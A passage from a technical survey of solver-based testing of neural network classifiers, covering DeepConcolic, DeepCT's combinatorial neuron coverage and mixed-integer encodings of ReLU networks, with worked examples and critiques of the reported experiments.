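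For neuron coverage, the score in step 2 is the neuron's weighted sum multiplied by a factor for its layer. An inactive neuron has a negative sum, so the neuron closest to activation gets the highest score. The factor accounts for differences in typical values between layers. In an example from Sun and colleagues, sums go down to −10 in one layer and −100 in another. A neuron at −2 in the second layer is relatively closer to activation than a neuron at −1 in the first. Factors of 1/100 and 1/10 give these neurons scores of −0.02 and −0.1, so the neuron in the second layer correctly ranks higher. DeepConcolic estimates the factors from a large sample of inputs.

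The small network with inputs a and b shows how a good order can save a solver call. In this example, (0.1, 0.05) is the only seed and the layer factors are left out. The seed activates F1, G1 and G2, so neuron coverage still requires F2, F3 and G3, whose sums are −0.1, −0.05 and −0.45. If the tester began with G3, the LP would keep F1 active and F2 and F3 inactive. The sum for G3 would then be −f1, which is negative throughout that region, so the call would fail. DeepConcolic would begin with F3, for which the LP returns (0.075, 0.075). The sum for F3 is exactly zero there, which counts as active. DeepConcolic would then solve for F2. By the time it reached G3, one of the two new inputs would have a better score than the seed, and the LP has a solution from either of them. DeepConcolic would therefore cover the three neurons in three calls, one fewer than if it had started with G3.

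However, a good score does not guarantee a solution, because the fixed states of earlier neurons may prevent the sum from crossing zero even when it is close. The score is even cruder for sign-sign coverage, because it measures only how close the condition neuron is to flipping, while the LP must also flip the decision neuron. Sun and colleagues did not measure how many solver calls the ranking saves on a real network.

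### Three ways to find a new input

The LP in step 3 is the one from DeepCover, with small changes for the other criteria, so it still needs a distance that linear constraints can express, such as L-infinity. Euclidean (straight-line) distance does not work because the inputs within a given distance of a seed form a ball, and no finite list of linear inequalities can describe its curved surface exactly.

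The number of changed pixels, known as the L0 distance, isn't linear either, because a pixel counts as one whether it changes slightly or completely. A 0/1 variable for each pixel would handle this but would turn the LP into a MILP. Sun and colleagues instead use a global optimisation method that some of them had developed earlier. It treats the requirement as the objective and searches for an input that meets it with few changed pixels. Unlike the LP, it lets the earlier neurons change state. Calling this symbolic analysis is a stretch, but Sun and colleagues justify the term by pointing out that such methods, like constraint solvers, work with a whole set of test cases in a single run.

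The remaining method, compass search, is for tests of the network's Lipschitz constant. This constant is the largest possible ratio between the change in the output and the change in the input. If it is 10, changing the input by 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.1. A network with a large constant can react strongly to tiny changes, which makes it more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard. DeepConcolic instead takes a proposed value c and tries to refute it by finding two inputs near a given image whose ratio is greater than c. (The paper's formula uses the values of the input layer, for which the ratio would always be 1. It presumably means the outputs.)

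Compass search needs no gradients. In its basic form it tries a step in each direction, moves if the result improves, and shortens the step if no direction helps. DeepConcolic uses it in alternating rounds:

- It holds the original image fixed and searches a small region around it for the input whose output differs most.
- It then holds that input fixed and searches the same region for a better partner.
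- It swaps the roles of the two inputs and continues until the ratio exceeds c or stops improving.

If the search succeeds, the two inputs prove that c is too small. If it fails, c could still be too small, because the best ratio found is only a lower bound on the true constant.

### Coverage compared with DeepXplore

Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on a 24-core machine with 125 GB of memory and a 12-hour limit, averaging coverage over at least ten runs. They used one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, which searches with gradients instead of a solver. Both tools started from a single random image. DeepXplore has three modes, which change the lighting, cover one rectangle or add many small black patches.

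| Tool and setting | MNIST neuron coverage | CIFAR-10 neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L-infinity (LP) | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, changed pixels | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, one rectangle | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, black patches | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic had higher coverage throughout, but on CIFAR-10 its LP method was less than two percentage points ahead of DeepXplore's best mode, and DeepXplore finished in seconds. A fairer comparison would have given DeepXplore more seeds until both tools had used the same time, particularly since it normally works with many images. High neuron coverage is also a modest achievement, since ordinary images can reach it without a solver.

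In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) retested both tools on eight networks, four for MNIST and four for photographs of house numbers. They gave DeepXplore 500 seeds. DeepConcolic got one seed and 12 hours, as in the original experiments, and used the global optimisation method. DeepXplore's coverage equalled or exceeded DeepConcolic's on every network. On the MNIST architecture from the original DeepConcolic experiments, which has 1,300 neurons by their count, DeepXplore covered 73.3% of neurons and DeepConcolic 63.1%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Dola and colleagues counted a neuron as covered only if its output exceeded 0.25. But they show that DeepConcolic's lead depended on how Sun and colleagues set up the comparison.

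Dola and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the generated images were valid. They trained a separate network to estimate how likely an image is under the training data, and counted an image as invalid if its estimate fell below a cut-off chosen to separate digits from pictures of clothing. Every input from DeepConcolic was invalid by this standard, on all eight networks, though a person might still recognise the digit in many of them. The result suggests that closeness to a labelled example, which is all that DeepConcolic checks, doesn't ensure a realistic image. It applies only to the global optimisation method, not the LP.

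### Adversarial examples and Lipschitz tests

Sun and colleagues counted a misclassified test as adversarial if it was within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 from the original input or differed from it in at most 100 pixels. The table gives the share of adversarial examples for each criterion.

| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, changed pixels | CIFAR-10, changed pixels |
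|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Only the neuron coverage tests started from a single seed. For the other two criteria, Sun and colleagues started with 1,000 images and tested only a subset of the neurons. They left out sign-sign coverage with changed pixels because global optimisation required too much computation, and they describe the neuron boundary coverage they reached as limited. DeepConcolic supports all these criteria in principle, but the experiments tested a whole network only for neuron coverage, the easiest criterion.

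The 0.02% for sign-sign coverage on MNIST is one adversarial example in 5,000 tests. DeepCover's share for the same criterion was at least 1.5% on every network. The paper does not explain the drop, but the networks differ, and the 1,000 starting images would lower the percentage if they count as tests. On both datasets, the stricter sign-sign criterion produced a smaller share of adversarial examples than plain neuron coverage.

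The choice of distance had a large effect too. With neuron coverage, the L-infinity distance gave far more adversarial examples on MNIST, while counting changed pixels gave more on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria under several distances. Because the percentages depend on the distance, they should not be read as a measure of how robust a network is. Some of the adversarial examples are as close to the original as possible, differing by a single brightness level out of 255 or by a single pixel.

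For the Lipschitz tests, Sun and colleagues tried 2,000 values of c, from 0.01 to 20, on 50 images from each dataset. The baseline drew up to a million random pairs of inputs near each image. On the first MNIST image, the largest ratio among the random pairs was 3.23, while compass search reached 10.38. A pair with a ratio of 10.38 refutes every smaller value of c at once, so the result for each image is one number, the largest ratio found, although Sun and colleagues present it as coverage of a range of constants. Compass search was clearly better at finding large ratios, but random pairs are an easy baseline to beat because most pairs in such a high-dimensional region have small ratios. The experiment also did not include a gradient search.

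### Vehicle tracking and the 2021 tutorial

The programme of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE, 2019) included a demonstration of DeepConcolic and described it as rigorous enough for safety-related applications. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) applied DeepConcolic to a system that follows vehicles in aerial video. Each frame has 12,000 by 10,000 pixels and covers about 35 square kilometres, so a vehicle is less than ten pixels long. One network decides whether a small window contains a moving vehicle, and another locates vehicles in larger patches. A Kalman filter, a standard formula for estimating motion that involves no learning, then predicts the vehicle's next position and matches it with the nearest detection.

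DeepConcolic altered between one and four successive frames so that the networks missed the vehicle. Some tracks went badly wrong, while others left the true path briefly and returned to it because the Kalman filter made up for the missed detections. Altering more frames did not always do more damage. In one case, changing frames 9 and 10 threw the track further off than changing frames 9, 10 and 11. This may be because the filter searches a wider area after each missed detection, which can lead it to the wrong vehicle or back to the right one. The results show that an adversarial example for a network does not necessarily make the system containing it fail, but they are a handful of example tracks without success rates, so they don't show how often the system recovers.

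*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the tool. It accepts feedforward classifiers with fully connected, convolutional, max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch), dropout, flatten and reshape layers. Neuron and sign-sign coverage apply only to layers that end in a ReLU. By default, DeepConcolic uses free LP solvers such as GLPK and CBC, which it calls by writing each problem to a file. The tutorial recommends CPLEX or Gurobi for speed, because Python can call them directly. A new optional filter rejects generated inputs that are outliers compared with the training data.

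The tutorial's sample runs use a convolutional network with 26,916 hidden neurons. It classifies pictures of clothing that have the same format as MNIST digits.

| Requirement and method | Rounds | Time | Coverage before and after | New tests | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, changed pixels | 100 | under 1 minute | 36.49% to 56.94% | 92 | 4 |
| Neuron coverage in the first layer, LP | 10 | under 15 minutes | 37.49% to 37.84% | 10 | 0 |
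| Sign-sign coverage, LP with CPLEX | 10 | under 15 minutes | 0% to 0.0034% | 3 | 0 |

The LP run for neuron coverage activated 75 new neurons out of the 21,632 in the first layer. If each further call took a minute and a half and added as many neurons as the average call in this run, covering the rest of that layer would take about 45 hours. The sign-sign run did worse, although it used CPLEX and left out the deepest ReLU layer. Its LPs often had more than 100,000 constraints, compared with fewer than 4,000 in DeepCover's largest fully connected network, and its coverage corresponds to four pairs in 116,000. These runs are short demonstrations, not benchmarks, but they show why the tutorial restricts the LP to a few layers.

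Another sample run shows how the loop can waste solver calls despite the ranking. One random input covered all but three neurons (99.38% coverage) in a fully connected network for recognising human activities from phone sensors. The LP method then made 100 attempts from its single seed, and every LP was infeasible. Berthier and colleagues conclude that no suitable input exists near that seed, but the failures don't establish this, because each LP searches only among inputs that share the seed's activation pattern in the earlier layers. In a separate run, global optimisation covered the last three neurons in three rounds.

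### Concolic testing since DeepConcolic

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 studies in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. Their section on concolic testing discusses only DeepConcolic and DeepCover. They argue that symbolic descriptions of networks are ambiguous because networks have no explicit control flow, and that concolic testing is limited by its "relatively shallow representation" of what a network does. They also doubt that such descriptions scale to large models.

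The charge of ambiguity seems wrong for ReLU networks, whose branches are exact, but the charge of shallowness is more convincing. An ordinary program may run entirely different code when it takes a different branch, whereas a network's output changes continuously as an input crosses a ReLU's boundary, so it is almost the same just before and just after the crossing. Reaching a new activation pattern is therefore much weaker evidence of new behaviour than reaching a new path in a program. This may be why so few of DeepConcolic's tests changed the predicted class.

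A newer concolic tester searches directly for a change of class instead of trying to increase coverage. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, tested three small Transformers (the type of network behind language models) and two much larger image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG16. Their solver handles logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Within 15 minutes per image, the tester changed the predicted class in 300 of 500 cases, compared with 75 for a search that used only the networks' outputs. It succeeded on 85 of 100 images for ResNet18, which has 11 million parameters.

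That is far beyond the size of DeepConcolic's networks, but the problem is much easier because the solver may change only one of an image's 3,072 input values. With a single unknown, the solver can handle even a long path condition. Random values for the same input succeeded in only 1% to 5% of cases, so the solver clearly helped. A stronger baseline would be to try all 256 brightness levels, which takes 256 runs of the network and no solver.

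Hong and colleagues also measured the effect of ranking, which the DeepConcolic experiments had not done. On a two-layer Transformer, solving the pending conditions in order of arrival succeeded on 56 of 100 images, with a median time of 468 seconds. Their ranking, which favours short paths and branches whose neurons strongly influence the prediction, raised the successes to 60 and cut the median to 230 seconds, not counting the time to calculate the influence scores. Nearly all of the gain came from favouring short paths, which on its own also gave 60 successes, with a median of 239 seconds. Ranking by influence alone succeeded on only 40 images, fewer than with no ranking, because it often selected branches deep in the network whose long path conditions were slow to solve.

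## Covering combinations of neurons with CPLEX: DeepCT

DeepCover's criteria, which DeepConcolic reused, concern neurons in adjacent layers. In June 2018, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied combinations of neurons within a single layer in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*. These neurons are not connected to each other, but together they determine the next layer's input, so Ma and colleagues wanted tests that vary them jointly. Their tool, DeepCT, uses DeepCover's LP generator, so CPLEX again finds the inputs. A shorter account of the same experiment, *DeepCT* by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, appeared at a software engineering conference in 2019.

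### Combinatorial testing in ordinary software

A device with 20 inputs that each take ten values has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, far too many to try. Testers can still find most faults if each fault involves only a few inputs. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is set to "High" and the timer to 20 minutes. Any test with those two settings exposes the fault, whatever the other settings are.

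Such faults seem to be common. Kuhn and colleagues cite 109 recalls of medical devices for which the records had enough detail. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions to trigger it. They also reviewed failures in a web browser, a web server and a large NASA data system, and none needed more than six conditions.

Covering every pair takes few tests because each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 190 pairs of settings. The device has 19,000 such pairs, and one tool covers them all with 180 tests. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. However, *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, warns that testing only pairs misses many failures, and advises testing combinations of four to six factors.

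Ma and colleagues treat each neuron in a layer as an input with two values, active and inactive, but the analogy is loose. The microwave fails whenever its two conditions hold, whereas a given combination of two neurons' states occurs in many correctly classified images, because the prediction depends on all the neurons' outputs. Kuhn and colleagues also require testers to group continuous values into classes whose members behave alike, but outputs of 0.01 and 10 both count as active and can affect the next layer very differently. The record of faults in ordinary software therefore gives little reason to expect that testing pairs of neurons is enough, and the case for the criterion depends on experiments with networks.

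### Sparse and dense coverage

For a chosen number t, DeepCT considers every group of t neurons in a layer. Each group has 2ᵗ possible settings, and a test set covers a setting if at least one test produces it. For a pair of neurons (t = 2), the settings are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), where 1 means active. Ma and colleagues define two main scores:

- sparse coverage is the share of groups for which the tests cover all 2ᵗ settings;
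- dense coverage is the share of all settings, added up over the groups, that the tests cover.

Their example is a layer of four neurons and a set of four tests.

| Test | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The layer has six pairs, each with four settings, which makes 24 settings in total. In every test n1 has the same state as n3, and n2 the same state as n4, so the tests never cover (0, 1) or (1, 0) for these two pairs. They cover all four settings of the other four pairs. Sparse coverage is 4 out of 6, or 66.6% (rounded down), and dense coverage is 20 out of 24, or 83.3%. Dense coverage makes a small test set look better than it is, because a single test covers one setting of every pair and so gives 25% coverage.

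Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) independently proposed dense coverage in the same month, in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*. They wanted to check whether the data for self-driving cars is varied enough. They suggested applying dense coverage to layers near the output, where an active neuron may indicate that the network has detected a high-level feature. They did not generate tests for it.

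If a tester could set each neuron directly, five tests would cover all 24 settings in the example. One would leave every neuron inactive, and each of the other four would activate all but a different neuron. Ten tests would cover a layer of 64 neurons in a similar way. The first would leave every neuron inactive, and each neuron would be active in a different set of five of the other nine tests. There are 126 such sets, enough for all 64 neurons. Any two sets share at least one test, and each includes a test that the other lacks, so every pair of neurons would take all four settings.

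Neurons in a network depend on the same input, which restricts their combinations. Covering every pair of settings would take four tests for three independent on/off switches. It takes six for the neurons F1, F2 and F3 in the small network with inputs a and b, leaving aside the point (0, 0). These neurons divide the plane into six regions and each region needs its own test, so covering only pairs saves no tests in this network.

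### From one seed to a set of tests

DeepCT takes the seeds one at a time. For each seed it does the following.

1. It lists the settings in the first hidden layer that no test for this seed has covered yet.
2. It picks one at random and writes an LP that requires the chosen neurons to have those states.
3. CPLEX looks for the input that meets the constraints at the smallest L-infinity distance from the seed.
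4. DeepCT runs the new input through the network, crosses off every setting that it covers, and checks whether the predicted class has changed.
5. Once it has dealt with the whole list or run out of time, it moves to the next layer and lists only the settings that the existing tests have missed.

In the small network, the seed (0.1, 0.05) activates F1, G1 and G2. If DeepCT picks the setting in which F2 and F3 are both active, the LP requires −2b > 0 and −a + b > 0, so both inputs must be negative, with a lower than b. With a margin of 0.001 in place of the strict inequalities, CPLEX would return (−0.0015, −0.0005), at a distance of 0.1015. This input also turns F1 off in the first layer, and turns G1 off and G3 on in the second. The LP encoded only one new setting, but the input covers a new setting for all three pairs in both the first and second layers.

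If the LP for a setting in the first hidden layer has no solution, no image can produce that setting (apart from rounding and the margin). In deeper layers, a setting may still be possible after a failed call, as with DeepCover. The 2018 version of DeepCT drops a setting after one attempt, successful or not. The 2019 pseudocode removes only settings that a test has covered, so DeepCT could keep retrying an impossible one until its time budget ran out.

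### Results on two digit classifiers

Ma and colleagues tested two fully connected MNIST classifiers, each about 97.5% accurate on new images. One has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, with 55,082 weights and biases in total. The other has hidden layers of 84, 42, 64, 42 and 84 neurons, with 79,454 in total.

Ma and colleagues began with 1,000 correctly classified images and made 10,000 random variants of each, changing every pixel by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The variants changed the prediction for 194 images on the smaller network and 178 on the larger one, or 266 distinct images in total. They removed these 266 because, they explain, images whose predictions can be changed by random noise often yield many adversarial examples, which would have inflated DeepCT's share. They then drew 50 of the remaining 734 images at random and ran DeepCT on them with t = 2.

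The table gives averages per seed, with coverage counted over all hidden layers. The first four columns of numbers come from Ma and colleagues. The last column, calculated from their running totals, gives the share of adversarial examples among only the tests added at each stage.

| Network and stage | Sparse coverage | Dense coverage | Tests so far | Adversarial so far | Adversarial among added tests |
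|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, random testing | 2.28% | 34.95% | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Smaller, layer 1 | 60.27% | 81.56% | 4,073 | 0.29% | 0.3% |
| Smaller, layer 2 | 76.94% | 91.98% | 6,768 | 2.17% | 5% |
| Smaller, layer 3 | 93.62% | 98.23% | 8,032 | 9.91% | 51% |
| Larger, random testing | 1.18% | 32.56% | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Larger, layer 1 | 46.96% | 75.10% | 8,547 | 1.87% | 2% |
| Larger, layer 2 | 68.91% | 87.52% | 11,573 | 3.53% | 8% |
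| Larger, layer 3 | 97.15% | 99.05% | 13,129 | 8.84% | 48% |
| Larger, layer 4 | 97.41% | 99.11% | 13,217 | 9.35% | 85% |
| Larger, layer 5 | 97.81% | 99.21% | 13,351 | 9.98% | 72% |

DeepCT found adversarial examples within a distance of 0.15 for all 50 seeds on both networks. Just under 10% of its tests were adversarial, but the share varied widely between layers. On the smaller network, the first layer accounted for half of the tests and produced about 12 adversarial examples per seed, while the third layer accounted for a sixth of the tests and produced about 650. Ma and colleagues remark that some layers may deserve more testing than others. Their experiment doesn't show why the layers differed, because the third layer's LPs dealt only with settings that thousands of earlier tests had missed. Such settings may need larger changes to the image, whatever their depth. Running the layers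 in reverse order would have helped separate the two explanations.

Tests generated for one layer also cover much of the other layers. The smaller network's first layer contains only 45% of its neuron pairs, but sparse coverage had reached 60% before DeepCT generated tests for the other layers.

Ma and colleagues also report the share of pairs with at least two settings covered and the share with at least three, which they call (0.5, 2)- and (0.75, 2)-completeness. Dense coverage must equal the average of the shares with at least one, two, three and four settings, and it does in every row of the table. The 2018 text mistakenly gives 99.03% as the larger network's share with at least three settings after layer 2. The table gives 82.55%, and only that figure fits the dense coverage.

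Coverage may have stopped short of 100% because some neurons never changed state. On the smaller network, 0.68% of pairs, or 31 of 4,528, never got beyond two settings. One such neuron in the 32-neuron layer would account for exactly this number, since it forms 31 pairs and each could take only two settings. The larger network's 0.97% is 104 pairs, which would fit one such neuron in a layer of 42 and one in the layer of 64. Neurons that are inactive for every input are a common by-product of training with ReLUs. If this explanation is right, no search could have reached 100% coverage on these networks.

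### Random noise as the only comparison

Random testing scores 0% in the table because Ma and colleagues chose seeds that 10,000 random variants could not break. Removing fragile seeds gives a more cautious estimate of DeepCT's success, but it also fixes the result of the comparison with random testing in advance.

The coverage figures are more informative, but random noise was bound to do badly on them too, because random changes to 784 pixels largely cancel in a neuron's weighted sum. If all the weights had the same size and no pixel were already at its limit, changing every pixel by 0.15 in the direction that raises the sum would move it 48 times as far as random noise typically does. A pair shows more than one setting only if at least one of its neurons changes state. On the smaller network, 66% of pairs showed only one setting across 10,000 variants, which suggests that roughly four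 in five neurons never changed state.

A gradient attack makes this kind of coordinated change, but aims it at the class scores instead of a single hidden neuron. It would have been the natural comparison, with the same 50 seeds and the same limit of 0.15, but neither version of the study includes it. The simplest gradient attack needs about two passes through the network per image, whereas DeepCT solved thousands of LPs. Ben Braiek and Khomh report that Ma and several of the same colleagues had already used four such attacks in DeepGauge, their earlier work on another set of coverage criteria. One was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step. If a one-step attack had produced adversarial examples from most of the 50 seeds, combination coverage would have added little as a way of finding them.

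Both versions also omit any comparison between pairs and other group sizes. Kuhn and colleagues found that interactions among a few parameters explain most faults, and Ma and colleagues suggest that their own results may extend this finding to neural networks. Supporting that would require showing that pairs expose more faults than single neurons do, and that triples add little. With results only for t = 2, the successes could equally come from solving thousands of LPs close to each seed, regardless of which neuron states the LPs require.

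### How the number of combinations grows

A layer of c neurons has c(c − 1)/2 pairs, each with four settings. This gives 18,112 settings for the whole 64-32-64 network and 42,840 for the larger one. A single layer of 4,096 neurons, the size of each fully connected hidden layer in the image classifier VGG16, has 33,546,240. The number of settings rises steeply with group size. With groups of three, the 4,096-neuron layer has 92 billion. With groups of four, the lower end of NIST's range, even a layer of 64 neurons has about 10 million.

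In ordinary combinatorial testing, such growth does little harm, because each well-designed test covers many new combinations. Under the scheme described above, 16 tests would cover every pair in a layer of 4,096 free switches. DeepCT is far less efficient. On the smaller network, each of its tests covers 4,528 settings, one per pair, but after the first test only about two of them are new on average. This is partly because the neurons cannot be set freely, and partly because CPLEX returns the input closest to the seed. That input tends to change as few neurons as possible, so most pairs stay in settings that earlier tests have covered. Minimizing the distance keeps the tests useful as adversarial examples but makes them inefficient for coverage. Ma and colleagues mention better ways of choosing combinations as future work.

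The experiment produced more than a million tests over the 50 seeds and two networks. Neither version gives running times. DeepCover's fastest LPs on networks of similar size took about half a second on a laptop. At that speed, a million LPs would take about six days in sequence, not counting failed calls. Ma and colleagues used a computer cluster, which can process seeds in parallel. If each test still added about two new settings, the layer of 4,096 neurons would need more than ten million tests for a single seed, and every LP would be larger.

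DeepCT's coverage is easy to measure. At one bit per setting, the table for the 4,096-neuron layer takes about 4 megabytes, and DeepCT can update it from each test separately. DeepCover's sign-sign coverage is harder to measure because it compares tests with one another. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the computation required grows with the square of both the number of inputs and the number of neurons, and leaves sign-sign coverage out of its experiments.

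Ma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the number of neurons in practical systems would "greatly hinder" test generation with constraints, and that CPLEX's scalability to real networks was "still a big concern". The 2019 version omits this discussion but lists more scalable generators as future work. Ben Braiek and Khomh also wrote in December 2018 that the scalability of solvers such as CPLEX "remains an issue", and that DeepCT was still unproven on large and complex networks.

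### Combinations without the solver

DeepCT's algorithm does not depend on CPLEX, since any method that finds an input with the wanted states will do. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) replaces the LP with the gradient search of Pei and colleagues, which increases the outputs of neurons that should be active, reduces those of neurons that should not, and also looks for inputs on which several networks disagree. The paper also extends the criterion to groups of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next, and requires all four settings of every pair within the group. This combines DeepCT's focus on a single layer with DeepCover's focus on adjacent layers.

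On three small convolutional networks for MNIST, 550 generated inputs reached 31% coverage on average, compared with 8.9% for ten random inputs. Updating the score took about two seconds even for the network with 651,720 groups. The coverage is far below DeepCT's, but the criterion is different and Sekhon and Fleming's search had much less freedom, because it could change only the brightness of the image. A gradient search can also get stuck on an inactive neuron, because the neuron's output stays at zero under small changes and the gradient gives no direction for activating it. An LP avoids this problem because it works with the neuron's weighted sum.

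Of the 550 inputs, 483 (87.8%) made the networks disagree. Sekhon and Fleming compare this with less than 10% for DeepCT and at most 11% for DeepCover, and conclude that their finer criterion performs better. The figures do not support this conclusion, because DeepCT's LPs do not require a change of class, while the gradient search directly targets disagreement. The search also started from all inputs, including any on which the networks already disagreed. Sekhon and Fleming themselves found that disagreement between networks is an unreliable oracle, which flags some correct predictions and misses some wrong ones.

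*CIT4DNN* applies combinatorial testing to the latent variables of a generative model instead of to neurons. Latent variables are a short list of numbers that the generative model turns into a realistic image. The tests cover combinations of their values and treat the network under test as a black box. Combinatorial testing suits latent variables better than neurons because a tester can set each variable independently, so a compact set of tests can cover the combinations as intended. The number of combinations also doesn't depend on the size of the network under test.

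## Encoding the whole network as a mixed-integer program

DeepCover, DeepConcolic and DeepCT copy the states of earlier neurons from an existing input before they call the LP solver, so they miss inputs that exist only under a different activation pattern. A mixed-integer program removes this restriction by representing each neuron's state as a 0/1 variable whose value the solver chooses. A single program therefore covers every pattern, and solving it can find the closest misclassified input in a region or prove that there is none.

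In the small network with inputs a and b, DeepCover's LP could not switch off G1 from the seed (0.1, 0.5), because it kept F1 and F3 active and F2 inactive. With a 0/1 variable for each of these three neurons, the solver can also search just below the origin. At (0, −0.001), for example, F1 and F3 are inactive, F2 is active and the sum for G1 is −0.014, while G2 and G3 stay active as the coverage criterion requires. This input is barely more than 0.5 from the seed, and no input at a distance of 0.5 or less would work, because the sum for G1 can be negative only if b is negative.

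### Four inequalities for one neuron

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum u always lies between −2 and 3 in the region under test. Let v be its output and z its 0/1 variable, with 1 meaning active. Four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ u
- v ≤ 3z
- v ≤ u + 2(1 − z)

With z = 1, the last inequality becomes v ≤ u, which together with v ≥ u makes the output equal to the sum. With z = 0, the inequality v ≤ 3z becomes v ≤ 0, so the output is zero and the sum cannot be positive. The constants 3 and 2 are large enough that each upper limit has no effect when it should not apply. Such a constant is traditionally written M, and the method is called a big-M encoding. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) use this version in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, taking the two constants from separate lower and upper bounds on the sum.

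The complete program has these inequalities for every hidden neuron and the equations for the weighted sums. To find the closest misclassified image, the solver minimises the distance t from the seed, as in DeepCover's LPs. If the seed is a 3, the program requires some other digit's score to be at least as high as 3's score. The tester can solve nine programs, one for each wrong digit, or add a few more 0/1 variables that let the solver pick the digit.

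If the solver proves that the smallest possible t is 0.08, no image closer than 0.08 to the original can fool the network. If the search runs out of time with a best solution of 0.12 and a proven lower bound of 0.05, the tester still has an adversarial example and knows that none exists closer than 0.05.

### The gap in the relaxation

Branch and bound begins by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. If the sum for the neuron above is 0, the true output is also 0, but the upper limits v ≤ 3z and v ≤ 2(1 − z) allow an output as high as 1.2, at z = 0.4.

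The next layer multiplies this false output by its weights and adds it to the false outputs of other neurons. The relaxation may therefore treat an image as misclassified when the real network classifies it correctly, and the solver can't discard the branch until it has fixed enough variables to rule out that false solution.

When a sum lies between a negative bound L and a positive bound U, the relaxation allows outputs up to −LU/(U − L) at a sum of 0. This maximum shrinks as the bounds tighten.

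| Bounds on the sum | Largest output allowed at a sum of 0 |
|---|---|
| −10,000 to 10,000 | 5,000 |
| −3 to 3 | 1.5 |
| −2 to 3 | 1.2 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 to 3 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 3 | 0 |

In the last row, the neuron's sum can never be negative, so the program can replace all four inequalities with v = u and drop z. If the upper bound is zero or less, the program can use v = 0 instead and also drop z. Tight bounds therefore reduce the error at each neuron and can remove 0/1 variables.

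The row from −3 to 3 uses the same constant on both sides, as does the encoding by Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*. They warn that a large M gives a weak relaxation.

### Finding tighter bounds

Interval arithmetic finds bounds with the least computation. It takes the range of each input and works out the smallest and largest possible sum, layer by layer. It treats the neurons of a layer as independent of each other, which *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives as the reason interval arithmetic's bounds are loose.

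In the small network, for example, interval arithmetic overestimates the maximum of the sum for G3. Within a distance of 0.1 from (0.1, 0), a lies between 0 and 0.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1, so the output of F2 is at most 0.2 and that of F3 at most 0.1. The sum for G3 is −f1 + 4f2 + 9f3, so interval arithmetic puts its maximum at 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. But F2 and F3 can't both be active, because F2 is active only when b is negative and F3 only when b is greater than a, which is never negative here. The true maximum is 0.8.

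A solver can find tighter bounds by maximising and minimising the neuron's sum, subject to the constraints for the earlier layers. This is an LP if z is relaxed, or a small MILP that gives the exact range if z must be 0 or 1.

| Method | Upper bound on the sum for G3 | Largest output allowed at a sum of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| LP | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| MILP | 0.8 | 0.42 |

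(The lower bound is −0.9 with all three methods.)

Computing bounds with LPs requires solving two extra optimisation problems per neuron. Tjeng and colleagues reduce this work by running interval arithmetic first and using the LP only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) adds that the quality of the interval bounds affects how efficient the later LPs are, so interval arithmetic remains useful even for neurons that also need an LP.

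The small MILPs grow harder in deeper layers, since each one contains all the layers before it. The tester can stop the solver at any time and still get a correct bound, because the solver keeps a proven upper bound on the sum it is maximising. Tjeng and colleagues point this out in response to Cheng and colleagues, who write that the bounds are correct only if the solver finishes.

### CPLEX on networks of up to 300 neurons

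Cheng and colleagues tested the encoding on single images, using CPLEX 12.7 with 12 threads and a one-hour limit. In each check, CPLEX had to determine whether a change of a given size could make at least two other classes score as high as the original one. The digit classifiers had two or four hidden layers of 50 neurons. The results include ten checks on each classifier, and the table shows how many CPLEX finished.

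| Encoding | 100 hidden neurons | 200 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| M = 10,000 everywhere | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Bounds from interval arithmetic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Bounds from small MILPs, early layers branched on first | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

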